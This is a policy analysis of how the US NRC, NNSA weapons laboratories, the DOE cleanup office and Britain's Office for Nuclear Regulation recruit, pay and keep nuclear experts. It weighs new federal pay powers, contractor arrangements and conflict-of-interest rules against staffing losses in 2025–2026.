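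The four-year appointments suit an agency whose workload rises and falls with reactor orders. If several companies apply to build reactors cooled by molten salt, the NRC could hire chemists who know the material and let their terms end when the reviews do. It would not be left with surplus specialists if the companies withdrew, as many did in the 2010s. But an experienced chemist would probably want extra money to leave a permanent job for a temporary one, and the law sets the same pay ceiling for both kinds of appointment. The only extra it offers is the hiring bonus, which permanent recruits can also get.

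Under the law, someone who has received a hiring bonus must wait more than a year for a performance bonus, and a performance bonus cannot take the person's total pay above the usual annual federal limit. The law's examples of exceptional performance include leading a "timely and efficient" licensing review, solving a new kind of regulatory problem and improving the agency's procedures. The examples don't include finding a serious flaw in a reactor design, which may slow a review. The executive director can reward that under a general category for other performance, but the examples may lead staff to think that speed is more likely to earn a bonus.

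The direct hire and pay-setting powers expire on September 30, 2034. If the commission certifies before then that it still needs them, they last until September 30, 2039. Employees keep salaries set under these powers even after the powers expire. The performance bonus has no expiry date.

### How much the ceiling rises

The ordinary cap on NRC salaries is level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is $197,200 in 2026. The new ceiling is level III, or $209,600. The law lets the agency add up to $12,400, or 6.3 percent, to the salary of someone at the top of the ordinary scale.

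That would not match the reactor company's offer of $240,000 a year in the earlier example. Over five years at 2026 rates, an expert would earn $986,000 at the ordinary ceiling, $1,073,000 at the new ceiling with one $25,000 performance bonus, and $1,200,000 at the company. The NRC could close about two-fifths of the gap but would still be $127,000 short.

For someone at the ceiling, the older bonus powers can be worth more. If the NRC applied the standard federal limit of 25 percent of salary, a retention bonus could raise that expert's pay for one year from $197,200 to $246,500, more than the company's offer. But a higher salary, unlike a bonus, counts toward the pension. Most federal employees earn a pension of 1 percent of their highest three-year average salary for each year of service. An engineer with 30 years of service who earned $12,400 more in each of the last three would get an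 extra $3,720 a year for life. That gives a retirement-eligible employee some reason to stay for three more years.

Comparing the two ceilings also understates what the NRC could do for mid-career people. A GS-13 engineer in Washington takes 18 years to reach the top of the grade, which pays $158,322. Under the new pay-setting power, the NRC could immediately pay a strong engineer with eight years' experience $175,000, without needing a vacancy at a higher grade. It could do this for any number of people, as long as their experience justified the salary.

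The agency also thinks its problem lies in mid-career pay. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026, says the agency often recruits well at entry level and trains people at considerable expense, then has more trouble keeping them as they near their peak value to outside employers. The pay gap widens with experience, specialization, and how easily a person's skills transfer to another employer. A regulator that could raise an employee's salary when a company tried to recruit them would have a better chance of keeping them than one that had to wait for the next step on the pay scale.

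### How many people the NRC could hire

The NRC can have up to 210 direct hires in permanent positions at once. If it also made 20 four-year appointments every year, it would have about 80 temporary staff after four years, for a total of about 290. Bunching appointments at the end of one fiscal year and the start of another could briefly raise the temporary group to 100. Robertson found that several published summaries of the law gave the permanent limit as 120, perhaps by swapping two digits.

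The 290 equal 10 percent of the 2,885 employees the NRC counted in January 2025. Robertson put the share at "almost 7%" in November 2024, which is too low because it would require a workforce of more than 4,100. By the end of June 2026 the agency had shrunk to roughly 2,300 employees, so the special hires could make up between 12 and 13 percent of the staff.

Under the new law, the NRC could appoint at most 230 people in the first year, fewer than half of the roughly 500 it has lost on net by GAO's count. It can still hire others through its older process without this limit, so the cap matters mainly for recruits who need a salary above $197,200 or a hiring bonus under the new law.

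### Why most of the powers went unused

The law gave the NRC 180 days to develop and carry out a plan for using the powers. The agency sent its report to Congress on December 17, 2024, about three weeks before the deadline, according to a list of tasks published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a research group that supports nuclear power. The NRC expected new hires and higher pay for existing staff to cost between $2.3 million and $5.5 million, Exchange Monitor reported. Even the higher amount, if spent in one year, would have been only about 0.6 percent of the agency's 2025 budget.

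About a month after the NRC submitted the plan, the new administration imposed its hiring freeze. By July 2026, GAO found, the agency had given 18 people performance bonuses totaling $335,000, an average of about $18,600 each. It had not hired anyone through the new direct hire power or used the pay-setting power. Its total spending was about 15 percent of the lower estimate in its plan.

The NRC said in its budget document that it had "not needed" the two unused powers because it expected a reorganization and further efficiencies, and that other powers had been enough for the little hiring it did. It told GAO that it also wanted to fully inventory its workforce and future needs, using the planning tool it has delayed several times.

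This is a reasonable explanation for not hiring. The freeze applied until January 2026, and until the reorganization was settled, managers could not be sure which teams would exist or how many people they would need. The NRC had already made the mistake once of hiring for reactors that were never built. Taking a few months to work out which specialists it lacked could have kept it from paying the wrong ones for years.

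The unfinished organization chart is a less convincing reason for not raising anyone's pay. The NRC could tell without it that an experienced inspector was worth keeping, and it already knew which skills were scarce. In its budget document, the NRC lists mechanical engineers, senior risk and reliability engineers, health physicists, emergency preparedness inspectors and the inspectors stationed at power plants as critical needs, and predicts that competition from private employers will keep attrition high. The NRC forecast 346 departures and 186 arrivals for fiscal 2026. By the end of June, with three months to go, 357 people had left and only 72 had joined.

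The NRC offered some employees retention bonuses under its older powers. Judging by the sums above, a bonus could be worth more than the new law's extra salary for employees already at the ordinary pay ceiling. But the published figures do not show how many people got one or how many of them stayed.

The agency probably had two other reasons to be reluctant. Fees from the companies it regulates would cover $756 million of the $892 million it requested for 2027, so those companies would pay most of the cost of a raise meant to stop them from hiring its staff. The NRC has said that it must weigh higher pay against its effect on fees. The agency was also trying to shrink through its former chairman's policy of passive downsizing. Managers told to let attrition reduce the workforce have little reason to spend money on preventing it, even when they are losing the people they most want to keep.

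NRC officials and most of the outside parties GAO interviewed thought the new powers would help, but were unsure they would be enough. By July 2026 the agency had a plan for using them but no measures for judging whether they worked, and GAO recommended that it address this. GAO had already asked the NRC in 2023 to measure the effect of its existing recruitment and retention bonuses, and two years later the agency was still running a pilot project to decide what to measure.

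Congress requires the NRC to state in each year's budget request how many people it has hired under the new power, how many have had their pay set outside the General Schedule, and how many temporary recruits left early. The first such report was due in February 2025, and the NRC completed it at the end of April. These counts will show whether the agency is using the powers. To find out whether the powers help it keep staff, the NRC would also have to compare employees who got more money with similar colleagues who didn't.

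### The bill to raise executives' pay

The NRC also counts senior executives among its critical needs, but section 502 leaves them out. In July 2026 Representative Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *NRC Staff Pay Alignment Act* (2026) to change that. A draft of the bill would let the chairman pay a "career appointee" up to 110 percent of the highest executive salary at the agency. In federal personnel law that term normally means a career member of the Senior Executive Service. The draft had the 110 figure in brackets, a sign that it was still open to negotiation, but Menendez's office also described the bill as giving senior staff a raise of up to ten percent.

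Adding 10 percent would raise the 2026 limit on executive salaries from $209,600 to $230,560, or from $228,000 to $250,800 if the agency has a certified appraisal system. The $250,800 limit is just below the top of the Executive Schedule.

The House passed the bill in November 2026, along with five others on nuclear energy. Its supporters had different reasons. Menendez argued that the Trump administration had attacked the independence of nuclear safety oversight and that the public needed a fully staffed regulator. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, presented the six bills as a way to improve licensing and speed reactor construction, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. A shortage of experienced managers hinders both safety oversight and licensing, which may explain why a raise for federal officials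 could win support from both parties in a year when the President planned to freeze most civilian pay.

The bill would help the NRC keep the leaders who have been retiring or moving to industry. It would do little for the technical experts below them, whose pay would still be capped at $209,600. It could even make it slightly harder to keep them in technical work, because an outstanding reactor physicist would have a stronger reason to stop reviewing reactors and apply for a management job that pays up to $41,200 more. The NRC could reduce that risk by making fuller use of its power to set specialists' pay.

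### Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission

The NRC has never tried a large, general raise, so there is no direct evidence of how many employees such a raise would keep. The closest American example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets and competes with banks and law firms for lawyers and accountants. Until 2002 it paid its staff on the General Schedule. The federal banking regulators had been free to set higher pay since 1989, and SEC salaries were roughly 25 to 40 percent lower than theirs.

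In fiscal 2000, about 15 percent of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners left, more than twice the rate for similar federal jobs. Congress exempted the agency from the General Schedule in January 2002, and it began paying higher salaries that May. In most of the next ten years, the SEC lost roughly 4 to 8 percent of its staff annually.

Most of the improvement came too early for the exemption to explain it. Attrition among the same professional staff had already fallen to about 9 percent in 2001. If it later settled at around 6 percent, six of the nine percentage points of decline came before the new salaries began. This split is rough because the later figures cover the whole agency. Pay may still account for some of the early decline, because OPM had approved special rates for certain SEC staff in 2001, and other staff may have stayed because they expected Congress to act.

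Attrition would probably have fallen somewhat even if salaries had stayed the same, because the job market was changing too. Internet stocks crashed in 2000, and banks and law firms that had been hiring SEC lawyers to work on share offerings soon needed fewer of them. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts, and accounting scandals at other companies followed. Congress then gave the SEC far more money and new responsibilities. An SEC lawyer in 2003 had fewer tempting outside offers than in 1999 and a more prominent job.

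The SEC's experience is better evidence that a regulator needs freedom over both pay and hiring. After the scandals, it had money for hundreds of new posts and could offer higher salaries, but it had trouble filling accounting jobs through the standard competitive process. In 2003 Congress let it hire accountants, economists and examiners outside that process. The NRC has had equivalent freedom since 1974 and still hires slowly, which shows that the legal power does not guarantee faster hiring.

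The size of the raise also limits the comparison. The SEC was closing a pay gap of a quarter or more for most of its staff, while section 502 adds 6.3 percent for people at the NRC's pay ceiling. But the NRC has a smaller gap with industry to close, because reactor engineers who leave usually cannot earn several times their public salary, as senior SEC lawyers can at large law firms. A modest raise might therefore sway more people at the NRC than at the SEC.

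Good pay did little to keep staff in 2025, when the administration was encouraging resignations. The SEC's salaries were still well above the General Schedule, yet its staff fell from about 5,000 to about 4,200 by that May, as the agency offered payments of up to $50,000 to employees who left. The NRC, which had very different pay rules, reported that its attrition rose from 7.6 percent in fiscal 2024 to 12.4 percent in fiscal 2025, mainly because of the deferred resignation program. Higher salaries might have persuaded some NRC experts to stay, but they could not have removed the uncertainty about the agency's future.

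A general raise is also an expensive way to prevent departures, because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed without it. Suppose the NRC paid each of 100 specialists $12,400 more a year, and their attrition fell from 10 percent to 7 percent. It would spend $1.24 million a year to keep three people, or about $413,000 for each. That is probably more than the salary of a new inspector during two years of training. The raise could still be worthwhile if losing a specialist delayed a reactor license or led the agency to miss a safety problem, since either could cost far more.

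Raising pay only for employees with outside offers would be cheaper, but it would encourage others to seek offers. The NRC could instead raise pay in one shortage occupation at a time and track the results. Health physicists would be a good first group because the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that they were leaving unusually fast even before the upheaval of 2025. If their attrition then fell by more than that of other NRC specialists over the same years, the agency would have better evidence about the effect of pay than the SEC's experience provides.

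## US nuclear weapons work: contracted laboratories and the officials who oversee them

Unlike the NRC, which employs most of its experts directly, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, gets most of its experts through contracts. Its roughly 1,800 federal employees oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to GAO's 2024 report on the federal staff, *National Nuclear Security Administration*. This makes NNSA the largest American test of whether a government can get around its own pay rules by hiring through contractors.

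### How a contracted laboratory works

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the Army needed physicists quickly and asked universities and companies to employ them. The government still owns the land, buildings and equipment. It signs a management and operating contract with an outside organization, which runs the site, hires the staff and charges the government its costs plus a fee. NNSA now spends more than $20 billion a year through nine such contracts, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 GAO report on how the agency structures them.

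Triad, a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle, operates the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. A weapons physicist there works for Triad and has no federal pay grade or federal pension. If the government gives the contract to another operator, most of the scientists keep their jobs but change employers. This happened in 2018, when Triad took over from another company.

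Three NNSA sites (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are research laboratories with the legal status of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The others, mainly factories and a test site, have management contracts without that status. The federal purchasing rule on these centers, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, allows an agency to use one only for a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The center gets unusual access to government data and to companies' confidential information. In return, it must be objective, have no organizational conflicts of interest and tell its sponsor everything about its affairs. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. The rule encourages long relationships, partly because continuity helps a center attract good people. Each agreement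 lasts at most five years, but the agency can renew it after a review.

Most agencies can use separate documents for the agreement to sponsor a center and the contract to run it. The Energy Department uses one document for both, under a standard clause available on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. The official who manages the contract therefore also polices the laboratory's independence.

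### What the laboratories can pay

Laboratory scientists are outside the General Schedule, but the Energy Department still controls their pay in three ways.

The Energy Department approves the laboratory's pay system as a whole. Under the department's rule on *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, contractors can generally decide what each employee earns, but they must follow pay policies, job classifications and salary schedules that the department has accepted, and stay within a limit on total raises. Each year the contractor compares its jobs with similar ones in salary surveys that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has approved, and uses the results to justify the raises it wants. NNSA must approve the plan if the proposed increase exceeds NNSA's salary budget projection.

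The department also reviews some individual salaries. If it reimburses at least half of a person's pay, the contractor needs approval to pay that person more than a threshold set by the official in charge of the contract.

Finally, Congress has limited how much of one person's compensation the government will reimburse on any contract. The limit for 2025 was $671,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). It rises each year with a national index of employment costs. The official announcement for 2026 was late, so Shire and Buchanan (2026), who are consultants to government contractors, calculated a limit of $695,000 in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*. The limit covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay. An agency head can make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other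 specialists whose skills the government would otherwise lose.

A contractor may pay an employee more than the reimbursement limit if it covers the excess itself, as the White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview* explains. A large defense company could do that with profits from its other business. A company that exists only to run one laboratory has little money apart from its fee, so for its staff the limit works much like a pay cap.

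At $695,000, the limit is about three and a half times the top General Schedule salary, and few laboratory scientists earn anything close to it. The salary surveys usually matter more. California requires employers to publish pay ranges in job advertisements, which gives some idea of salaries at Lawrence Livermore, near San Francisco. In 2024 and 2025 its advertisements offered experienced scientists and engineers roughly $145,000 to $185,000 at one level and $175,000 to $220,000 at the next. At 2026 rates, a federal employee in the same area earns about $133,000 to $173,000 at GS-13, and from about $157,000 to the $197,200 ceiling at GS-14. If those levels are comparable, the laboratory pays about a tenth more. (No official table matches laboratory levels to federal grades, and the laboratory figures are a year or two older.)

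The larger difference is at the top of the pay range, where a laboratory can promote an engineer past the federal ceiling, to $230,000 or $250,000, without a new law. That is enough to match many private offers to nuclear engineers. To exceed the median pay of a software engineer at an AI company, the laboratory would have to pay nearly the legal limit, which its approved salary schedules would rarely allow. A package of $1 million or more for a senior AI researcher would need an exception, as it would at the AI laboratory that some have proposed for the Commerce Department.

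### Whether the laboratories keep their staff

The contractors have mostly been able to fill their jobs. A companion to the report on federal staff, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), covered six contractors running seven sites. Six of the sites had at least 93 percent of the staff they planned for in every year GAO examined, and most reached or came close to 100 percent in most years. The seventh site tracks hiring instead and exceeded its hiring goal in 2022. Between 80 and 93 percent of outside candidates who got an offer accepted it.

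These results are good, but the targets are easier to meet than they seem, because the contractors write their own staffing plans and can revise them during the year as money and work change. Even so, representatives of three sites said that reaching the planned numbers had taken considerable effort. They had particular trouble finding scientists, engineers and radiation control technicians, and four of the six contractors said there were few candidates for critical jobs above entry level. Anyone who works on weapons also needs a high-level security clearance, which only US citizens can get.

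Attrition at the laboratories ranged from 5.3 percent to a little over 12 percent a year between fiscal 2018 and 2023, about the same as in the federal government. So the freedom to pay more did not give the laboratories noticeably better retention than the civil service. They might have lost more people without it, because the jobs have other disadvantages. Contractors mentioned remote sites, expensive housing, poor local schools and classified work that nobody can do from home.

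All six contractors said that limits on pay and benefits made it hard to compete. One told GAO that it could match other employers' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options. Employing scientists through a contractor instead of the government does not solve that problem, because the laboratory has no stock to offer either.

The contracted laboratories also cannot change pay and benefits quickly. NNSA guidance lists more than 40 personnel actions that need its review or approval, and as many as nine officials or offices may have to look at a request in addition to the branch that handles it. When one site asked to offer paid paternity leave, NNSA had to consider whether every other site would want it too. A contractor said that a decision on changing its pay and benefits could take three to six months. An engineer with an outside offer has usually accepted it by then.

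NNSA aims to decide within 60 days of a formal request. Both accounts could be true, because contractors often send drafts and discuss them with NNSA before the 60 days begin. NNSA didn't track how long reviews actually took, and GAO recommended that it start. One reason for the delays was that the federal branch handling the requests was short of staff, because the government had trouble filling its own jobs. The delays made it harder for contractors to hire.

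The best evidence on the effect of pay comes from 2022, when attrition had risen above 10 percent and NNSA let contractors give midyear raises. Attrition fell to about 8 percent in 2023, and NNSA officials credited the raises. But it also fell in government and industry that year, as the wave of resignations after the pandemic passed. The raises may have helped, but these figures don't show how much of the drop came from them and how much from a cooler job market.

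### Who judges the contractors' work

Federal employees decide what the laboratories should do, divide the money among projects and check the results. Each year NNSA and the contractor draw up an evaluation plan, and at year's end NNSA grades the contractor and decides how much of its fee it has earned. An official who grades a laboratory's work on an aging warhead has to know whether the laboratory asked the right questions and whether its tests could have found a defect. The United States stopped testing weapons with underground explosions in 1992, so the official has to follow an argument built from computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections of old parts.

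Without that knowledge, an agency depends on contractors to report their own mistakes. GAO's report on the federal staff cites an earlier independent analysis, which found that NNSA officials had been too slow to notice that a major project was over budget and behind schedule. NNSA eventually canceled the project, partly because of this weak oversight. An internal review in 2020 found that NNSA had too few federal employees for technical oversight of contractors on two weapons programs, according to Government Executive (2024).

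NNSA has known for years that it was short of staff. According to GAO, a 2018 study with OPM concluded that the agency needed 1,928 full-time posts, and a second study in 2020 raised the number to 2,369. Congress had limited NNSA to 1,890 employees and repealed the limit only in fiscal 2023. Even then, NNSA planned to ask for just 2,166 posts in 2026. The pay table did not cause this shortage. Legislators who want a small civil service can cap the number of officials while letting the number of contractor employees grow, because those employees do not count as part of the federal workforce.

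Contracting also creates another competitor for federal staff. GAO lists NNSA's own contractors among the employers the agency competes with, alongside the Defense Department and the defense industry. A federal engineer who oversees Los Alamos knows the laboratory's work, already has the clearance, and could often earn more by working there. Giving the laboratories more freedom over pay therefore makes it harder to keep good people in the offices that supervise them.

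### The cuts of 2025

NNSA grew in 2024 and had 1,991 federal employees at the start of fiscal 2025. By March 2026 it had 1,755, a fall of 11.9 percent, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026. GAO said the number fell mainly because the agency hired very few people and many employees chose to retire or resign.

*The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that goes through GAO's report in detail, reports that NNSA hired only 35 people in 2025 while 256 left. The hiring freeze exempted national security jobs, and NNSA used the exemption. Presidential policy told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, which would have allowed NNSA 64 hires if the limit applied to its exempt jobs at all. The agency had also stopped its workforce planning in response to the President's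 directives, so it may not have known whom to hire.

Of the 256 who left, 112 took the government-wide deferred resignation offer. The program was supposed to exclude national security positions and any others an agency chose. NNSA officials confirmed that several applications were ineligible, but GAO's report does not explain which positions were excluded. NNSA laid nobody off, so, as at the NRC, employees largely determined which skills the agency would lose. People in what NNSA calls mission-critical occupations, such as nuclear engineers and contract specialists, left faster than the rest. Their number fell from 983 to 849, or 13.6 percent.

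A lack of money was not the obstacle, since Congress raised NNSA's budget for federal salaries and expenses from $475 million in fiscal 2023 to $525 million in fiscal 2026, even as the staff shrank.

The losses reached the offices that do the checking:

| NNSA office | Fall in staff |
| --- | --- |
| Environment, Safety, and Health | 24% (79 to 60) |
| Management and Budget | nearly 22% |
| Nevada field office | about 21% |
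| Los Alamos field office | about 18% |
| Y-12 field office, Tennessee | about 15% |

Officials told GAO that they had cut back some federal oversight, including of nuclear material security. At one field office, which GAO did not name, the staff overseeing that security shrank by about 40 percent. These employees check that the contractor's guards, alarms and accounting could stop someone from stealing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Contractors still guard the material, but with fewer federal staff checking their work, a weakness that the contractor has missed or would prefer not to report may go unnoticed for longer.

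The contractors meanwhile had about 70,000 people, or about 40 for each federal employee, up from about 31 in the 2024 report. Part of the increase arises because GAO counted differently. Its earlier figure left out the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the later one probably includes that site's contractors. The workload is growing as well. NNSA is managing a $200 billion program to modernize weapons and factories over two decades. For fiscal 2027 it has asked for 10 percent more for federal salaries and expenses and 35 percent more for weapons work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The increase for weapons work is about 13 percent if the 2026 total includes $3.9 billion that Congress provided in a separate law.

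NNSA officials said they would make up for the missing staff with technology, including AI. They also told GAO that too few employees know how to use AI well, and that the rules for classified work restrict its use. AI could help a small team read contractors' reports and compare invoices with progress, but it is currently least available for the classified technical work where an outside check is hardest to replace.

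### The cleanup office

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which oversees contractors cleaning up after decades of weapons production, lost a much larger share of its federal staff, which fell from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal 2025. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) put the vacancy rate at 45 percent, measured against the 1,515 employees the office said in 2023 it needed. A year before the cuts, GAO had reported a rate of 17 percent and found that understaffing was already contributing to delays, higher costs and workplace accidents.

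Some specialties have almost no people to spare. The office lost 14 nuclear engineers during fiscal 2025 and had 19 at the end of the year, 8 of whom will be eligible to retire by 2030. More than half of its general engineering jobs were vacant. At the Carlsbad office in New Mexico, which oversees an underground repository for radioactive waste, all four facility-oversight jobs were vacant, NOTUS reported.

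Industry recruitment can explain little of this sudden loss. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 went through the deferred resignation program, which paid experts to stop working in fields where the government had been unable to hire enough of them. Across the Energy Department, the program cost at least $235 million in 2025 in pay for employees on leave, according to GAO's *DOE Workforce*, published in November 2026.

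OPM has since approved 174 hires for the cleanup office, some of whom will come from other parts of the department. The office is also proposing a smaller target of 950 employees, the American Nuclear Society reported. That change would eliminate most of the shortage without any hiring, since a staff of 856 would leave only about 10 percent of positions vacant. As of March 2026, officials had no plans to reduce the work to match. A lower target could be right if the old one was inflated, but the office would need to show which inspections and reviews it could do without.

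Hiring will not restore the lost experience quickly. The Spokesman-Review reported that the federal directors of certain projects at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, can need up to ten years to qualify fully. Officials were especially worried about 59 vacancies across the cleanup sites because those jobs are important to safety. They told GAO that the vacancies had not yet stopped any work, but that overloaded employees might burn out.

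The department has hired support contractors to fill some of the gaps in its staff. They can review schedules, calculate costs and draft reports, and a good one may know more than the official it replaces. But only a government employee can direct the main contractor or accept its work on the government's behalf. That employee now has to judge the support contractor's work as well, knowing that the support contractor may hope to work for the main contractor in the future.

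### How the NRC uses the same laboratories

The NRC also relies on the Energy Department's laboratories. Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, develops MELCOR, the computer program the NRC uses to simulate how a reactor core would melt and how radioactive material would spread through the plant. Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee maintain other models for the NRC. The 1974 law that created the NRC requires the Energy Department to supply the research services that the NRC requests and pays for. Typically, an NRC office writes a description of the work, a laboratory proposes a team and a price, and the NRC signs an agreement with the department, which passes the job to the laboratory.

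Contracting with laboratories gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) access to specialists it could not keep busy full-time. An expert on how molten fuel erodes concrete might have three months of NRC work in a year and spend the rest on research for someone else. The laboratory can also pay that person more than the NRC could. The NRC's own staff still write the safety evaluation and decide whether to recommend a license. They therefore have to know enough to choose what to ask the laboratory and to challenge its findings, but the agency has been losing the people who can do this.

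Sharing specialists creates a conflict of interest when they also work for the nuclear industry or its government sponsor, the Energy Department. Congress separated the NRC from the government's nuclear research in 1974 because it did not want one agency both promoting and regulating reactors. The Energy Department inherited the job of promoting them, and now pays for new reactor designs and for much of the laboratories' other work. It also gives reactor developers vouchers that cover most of the cost of a laboratory's help. A team at Oak Ridge, which ran an experimental molten salt reactor in the 1960s, might help a company calculate how its design sheds heat. If the NRC later wanted an independent check of that calculation, the best-qualified people in the country might be the ones who did it.

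Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) must generally be free of organizational conflicts, and they may work for customers other than their sponsor only if private firms can't provide the service. Under Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must first disclose any interests that could bias the work or give them an unfair advantage. The NRC may then sign an agreement if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that the parties have avoided it. If neither is true, it may still sign if doing so is in the national interest and the agreement includes conditions to reduce the conflict.

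The NRC's standard contract clause contains some of those conditions. A contractor may not help a company with an NRC review or inspection that covers substantially the same subject as the contractor's own work for the NRC. A contractor that works for the NRC at a company's site may not take similar work from that company until a year after the NRC work ends. Read strictly, such terms would stop the Oak Ridge team from checking its own calculation, and might keep the laboratory from taking any money from the developer while the NRC was reviewing the design.

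In 2005, Congress allowed the NRC to hire the Energy Department, or the operator of one of the department's facilities, despite a conflict of interest that nobody can reduce, if the NRC finds adequate justification. The exception does not cover private consultants. In some specialties, all of the available experts work at one or two laboratories, so a flat ban would leave the NRC with no outside advice. But the exception is most useful for unfamiliar reactor designs, where the NRC's own staff have the least experience and most need an adviser without a stake in the outcome.

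Disclosure also depends on the contractor's honesty, and on its knowing what its other divisions are doing. In the 1990s the NRC hired the consulting company SAIC to help it decide when industry could recycle slightly radioactive metal and other materials. SAIC told the agency it had no conflicts of interest, but it had business ties to companies that stood to gain from recycling. The government sued, and a jury found against SAIC in 2008. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract but overturned the larger fraud verdict, partly because the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew without requiring proof that any one of them knew all of it. A national laboratory with thousands of staff and hundreds of customers could also fail to disclose a conflict without anyone intending to hide it.

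The NRC can lower the risk by choosing a laboratory that has not worked for the developer. Where only one laboratory has the expertise, the NRC can require a separate team. Both teams would still report to the same management, however, and the laboratory would still want the developer's future business. The most reliable safeguard is an NRC engineer who can run the laboratory's model, change the assumptions and see whether the conclusion holds. Laboratories and reactor companies would also like to hire such engineers.

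## Britain and France: nuclear experts employed outside the civil service

Britain and France have both employed nuclear experts in public bodies outside the civil service. In Britain, these experts work for the regulator, whose inspectors can stop a plant from operating. In France, they worked for the institute that advised the regulator, while the regulator's own staff were mostly civil servants. France merged the two bodies in 2025. Unlike the staff of American contracted laboratories, these experts work directly for a public body.

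### The shortage of British inspectors

In the 2000s Britain's nuclear inspectors belonged to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator. They were civil servants on HSE salaries. The government wanted new reactors, and the companies hoping to build them needed the same engineers.

The inspectors' union, Prospect, had been complaining about pay for years. During the 2005 pay round the government promised to review inspectors' salaries, and the review found a pay gap of 10 to 12 percent in October 2006, according to Prospect's *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout*. The union counted about 150 inspectors in 2007, 35 fewer than the existing work required. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was keeping some on past the age of 60.

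The government's own adviser soon agreed with the union, which had reason to exaggerate the shortage because it was seeking a raise. Tim Stone, who advised ministers on energy, reviewed the inspectorate in 2008 and found that it had 169 trained inspectors but needed 228. Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target* reports that he wanted to offer recruits 25 percent more and give existing staff a raise too. Fifty inspectors were due to retire within five years, according to Prospect's *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost*. Replacing them and filling the existing gap in that time would have required about 110 recruits, or 22 a year, even if nobody resigned.

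HSE raised inspectors' salaries. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the regulator later said the higher pay had improved staffing since January 2009, though it still had only 178 inspectors. The inspectors were civil servants when they got this raise, so Britain had begun to deal with the shortage before it changed their legal status.

### What the new regulator can pay

Stone had also recommended giving the regulator an independent governing body. The government first turned the inspectorate into an agency within HSE, called the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In April 2014 ONR became a public corporation, a separate agency that earns most of its income from charges. Under the *Energy Act 2013*, its employees are no longer civil servants, and ONR can set their pay and other terms of employment.

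Staff at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) kept the civil service pension under the *Energy Act 2013*. In 2025/26 ONR contributed 28.97 percent of salary to it, or about £25,000 a year for someone on the median ONR salary of £86,434. An inspector who moved from the old inspectorate to ONR could therefore earn more and still keep the pension, which was the best financial reason to work for the government.

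The government still controls pay at the top. According to ONR's *Corporate Governance Framework*, a minister must agree the chief executive's pay, consulting the Treasury where necessary. The UK government's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires Treasury approval for a package above £174,000, or a bonus above £25,000, when ministers make or approve an appointment at a public corporation. These controls affect only one person at ONR, Mike Finnerty, who is both chief executive and chief nuclear inspector and earns between £210,000 and £215,000 a year. Nobody else at ONR received more than £153,472 in 2025/26.

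The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) follows Cabinet Office guidance when it sets pay for its 11 most senior posts, but has much more freedom with its other employees, roughly 670 people. According to ONR's framework document (2018), the standard Cabinet Office spending controls do not apply to it, although some of the government's financial rules do. The Department for Work and Pensions, which supervised ONR until August 2026, approved its plans, accounts and borrowing, but did not set inspectors' salaries.

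ONR can use this freedom because the companies it regulates pay for most of its work. Its fees brought in £99.5 million in 2025/26, and its staff cost £76.5 million, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Raising everyone's pay by 10 percent would cost about £7.7 million and raise fees by nearly 8 percent. Unlike the American NRC, ONR can spend its fees without a yearly vote in the legislature, though it must justify the fees to the companies and keep its supervising department's approval for its plans.

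### Recruitment before and after 2014

ONR aims to pay more for nuclear roles than three-quarters of employers do. Consultants found in a 2017 pay comparison that its nuclear roles paid 40.1 percent more than the nuclear market median, according to BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), the former business and energy department's review of the regulator's first eight years. A second comparison in 2019 confirmed that ONR's pay was competitive.

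Among all ONR employees, including administrators, half received at least £87,184 in 2025/26. That is above the normal pay of a British civil servant at Grade 6, the most senior grade below the Senior Civil Service. A quarter received at least £107,842.

| | Before the change of status | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 10–12% gap (2006) | Nuclear roles 40.1% above the market median (2017) |
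| Staff | 169 trained inspectors, 228 needed (2008) | 320 regulatory specialists (2015), 402 (2021) |
| Departures | 50 of about 170 inspectors due to retire within five years | About 20 of 650 staff leaving a year (2022); turnover of 6.1% (2025/26) |
| Average age | 52 (about 2012) | 47 (2022) |

The staff numbers in the table overstate a real improvement. ONR's 402 specialists include inspectors of security, transport and nuclear materials as well as safety, and the old inspectorate did not cover all of these jobs. ONR's growth from 320 to 402 specialists between 2015 and 2021, about a quarter in six and a half years, is a better measure because both figures date from after it became a public corporation.

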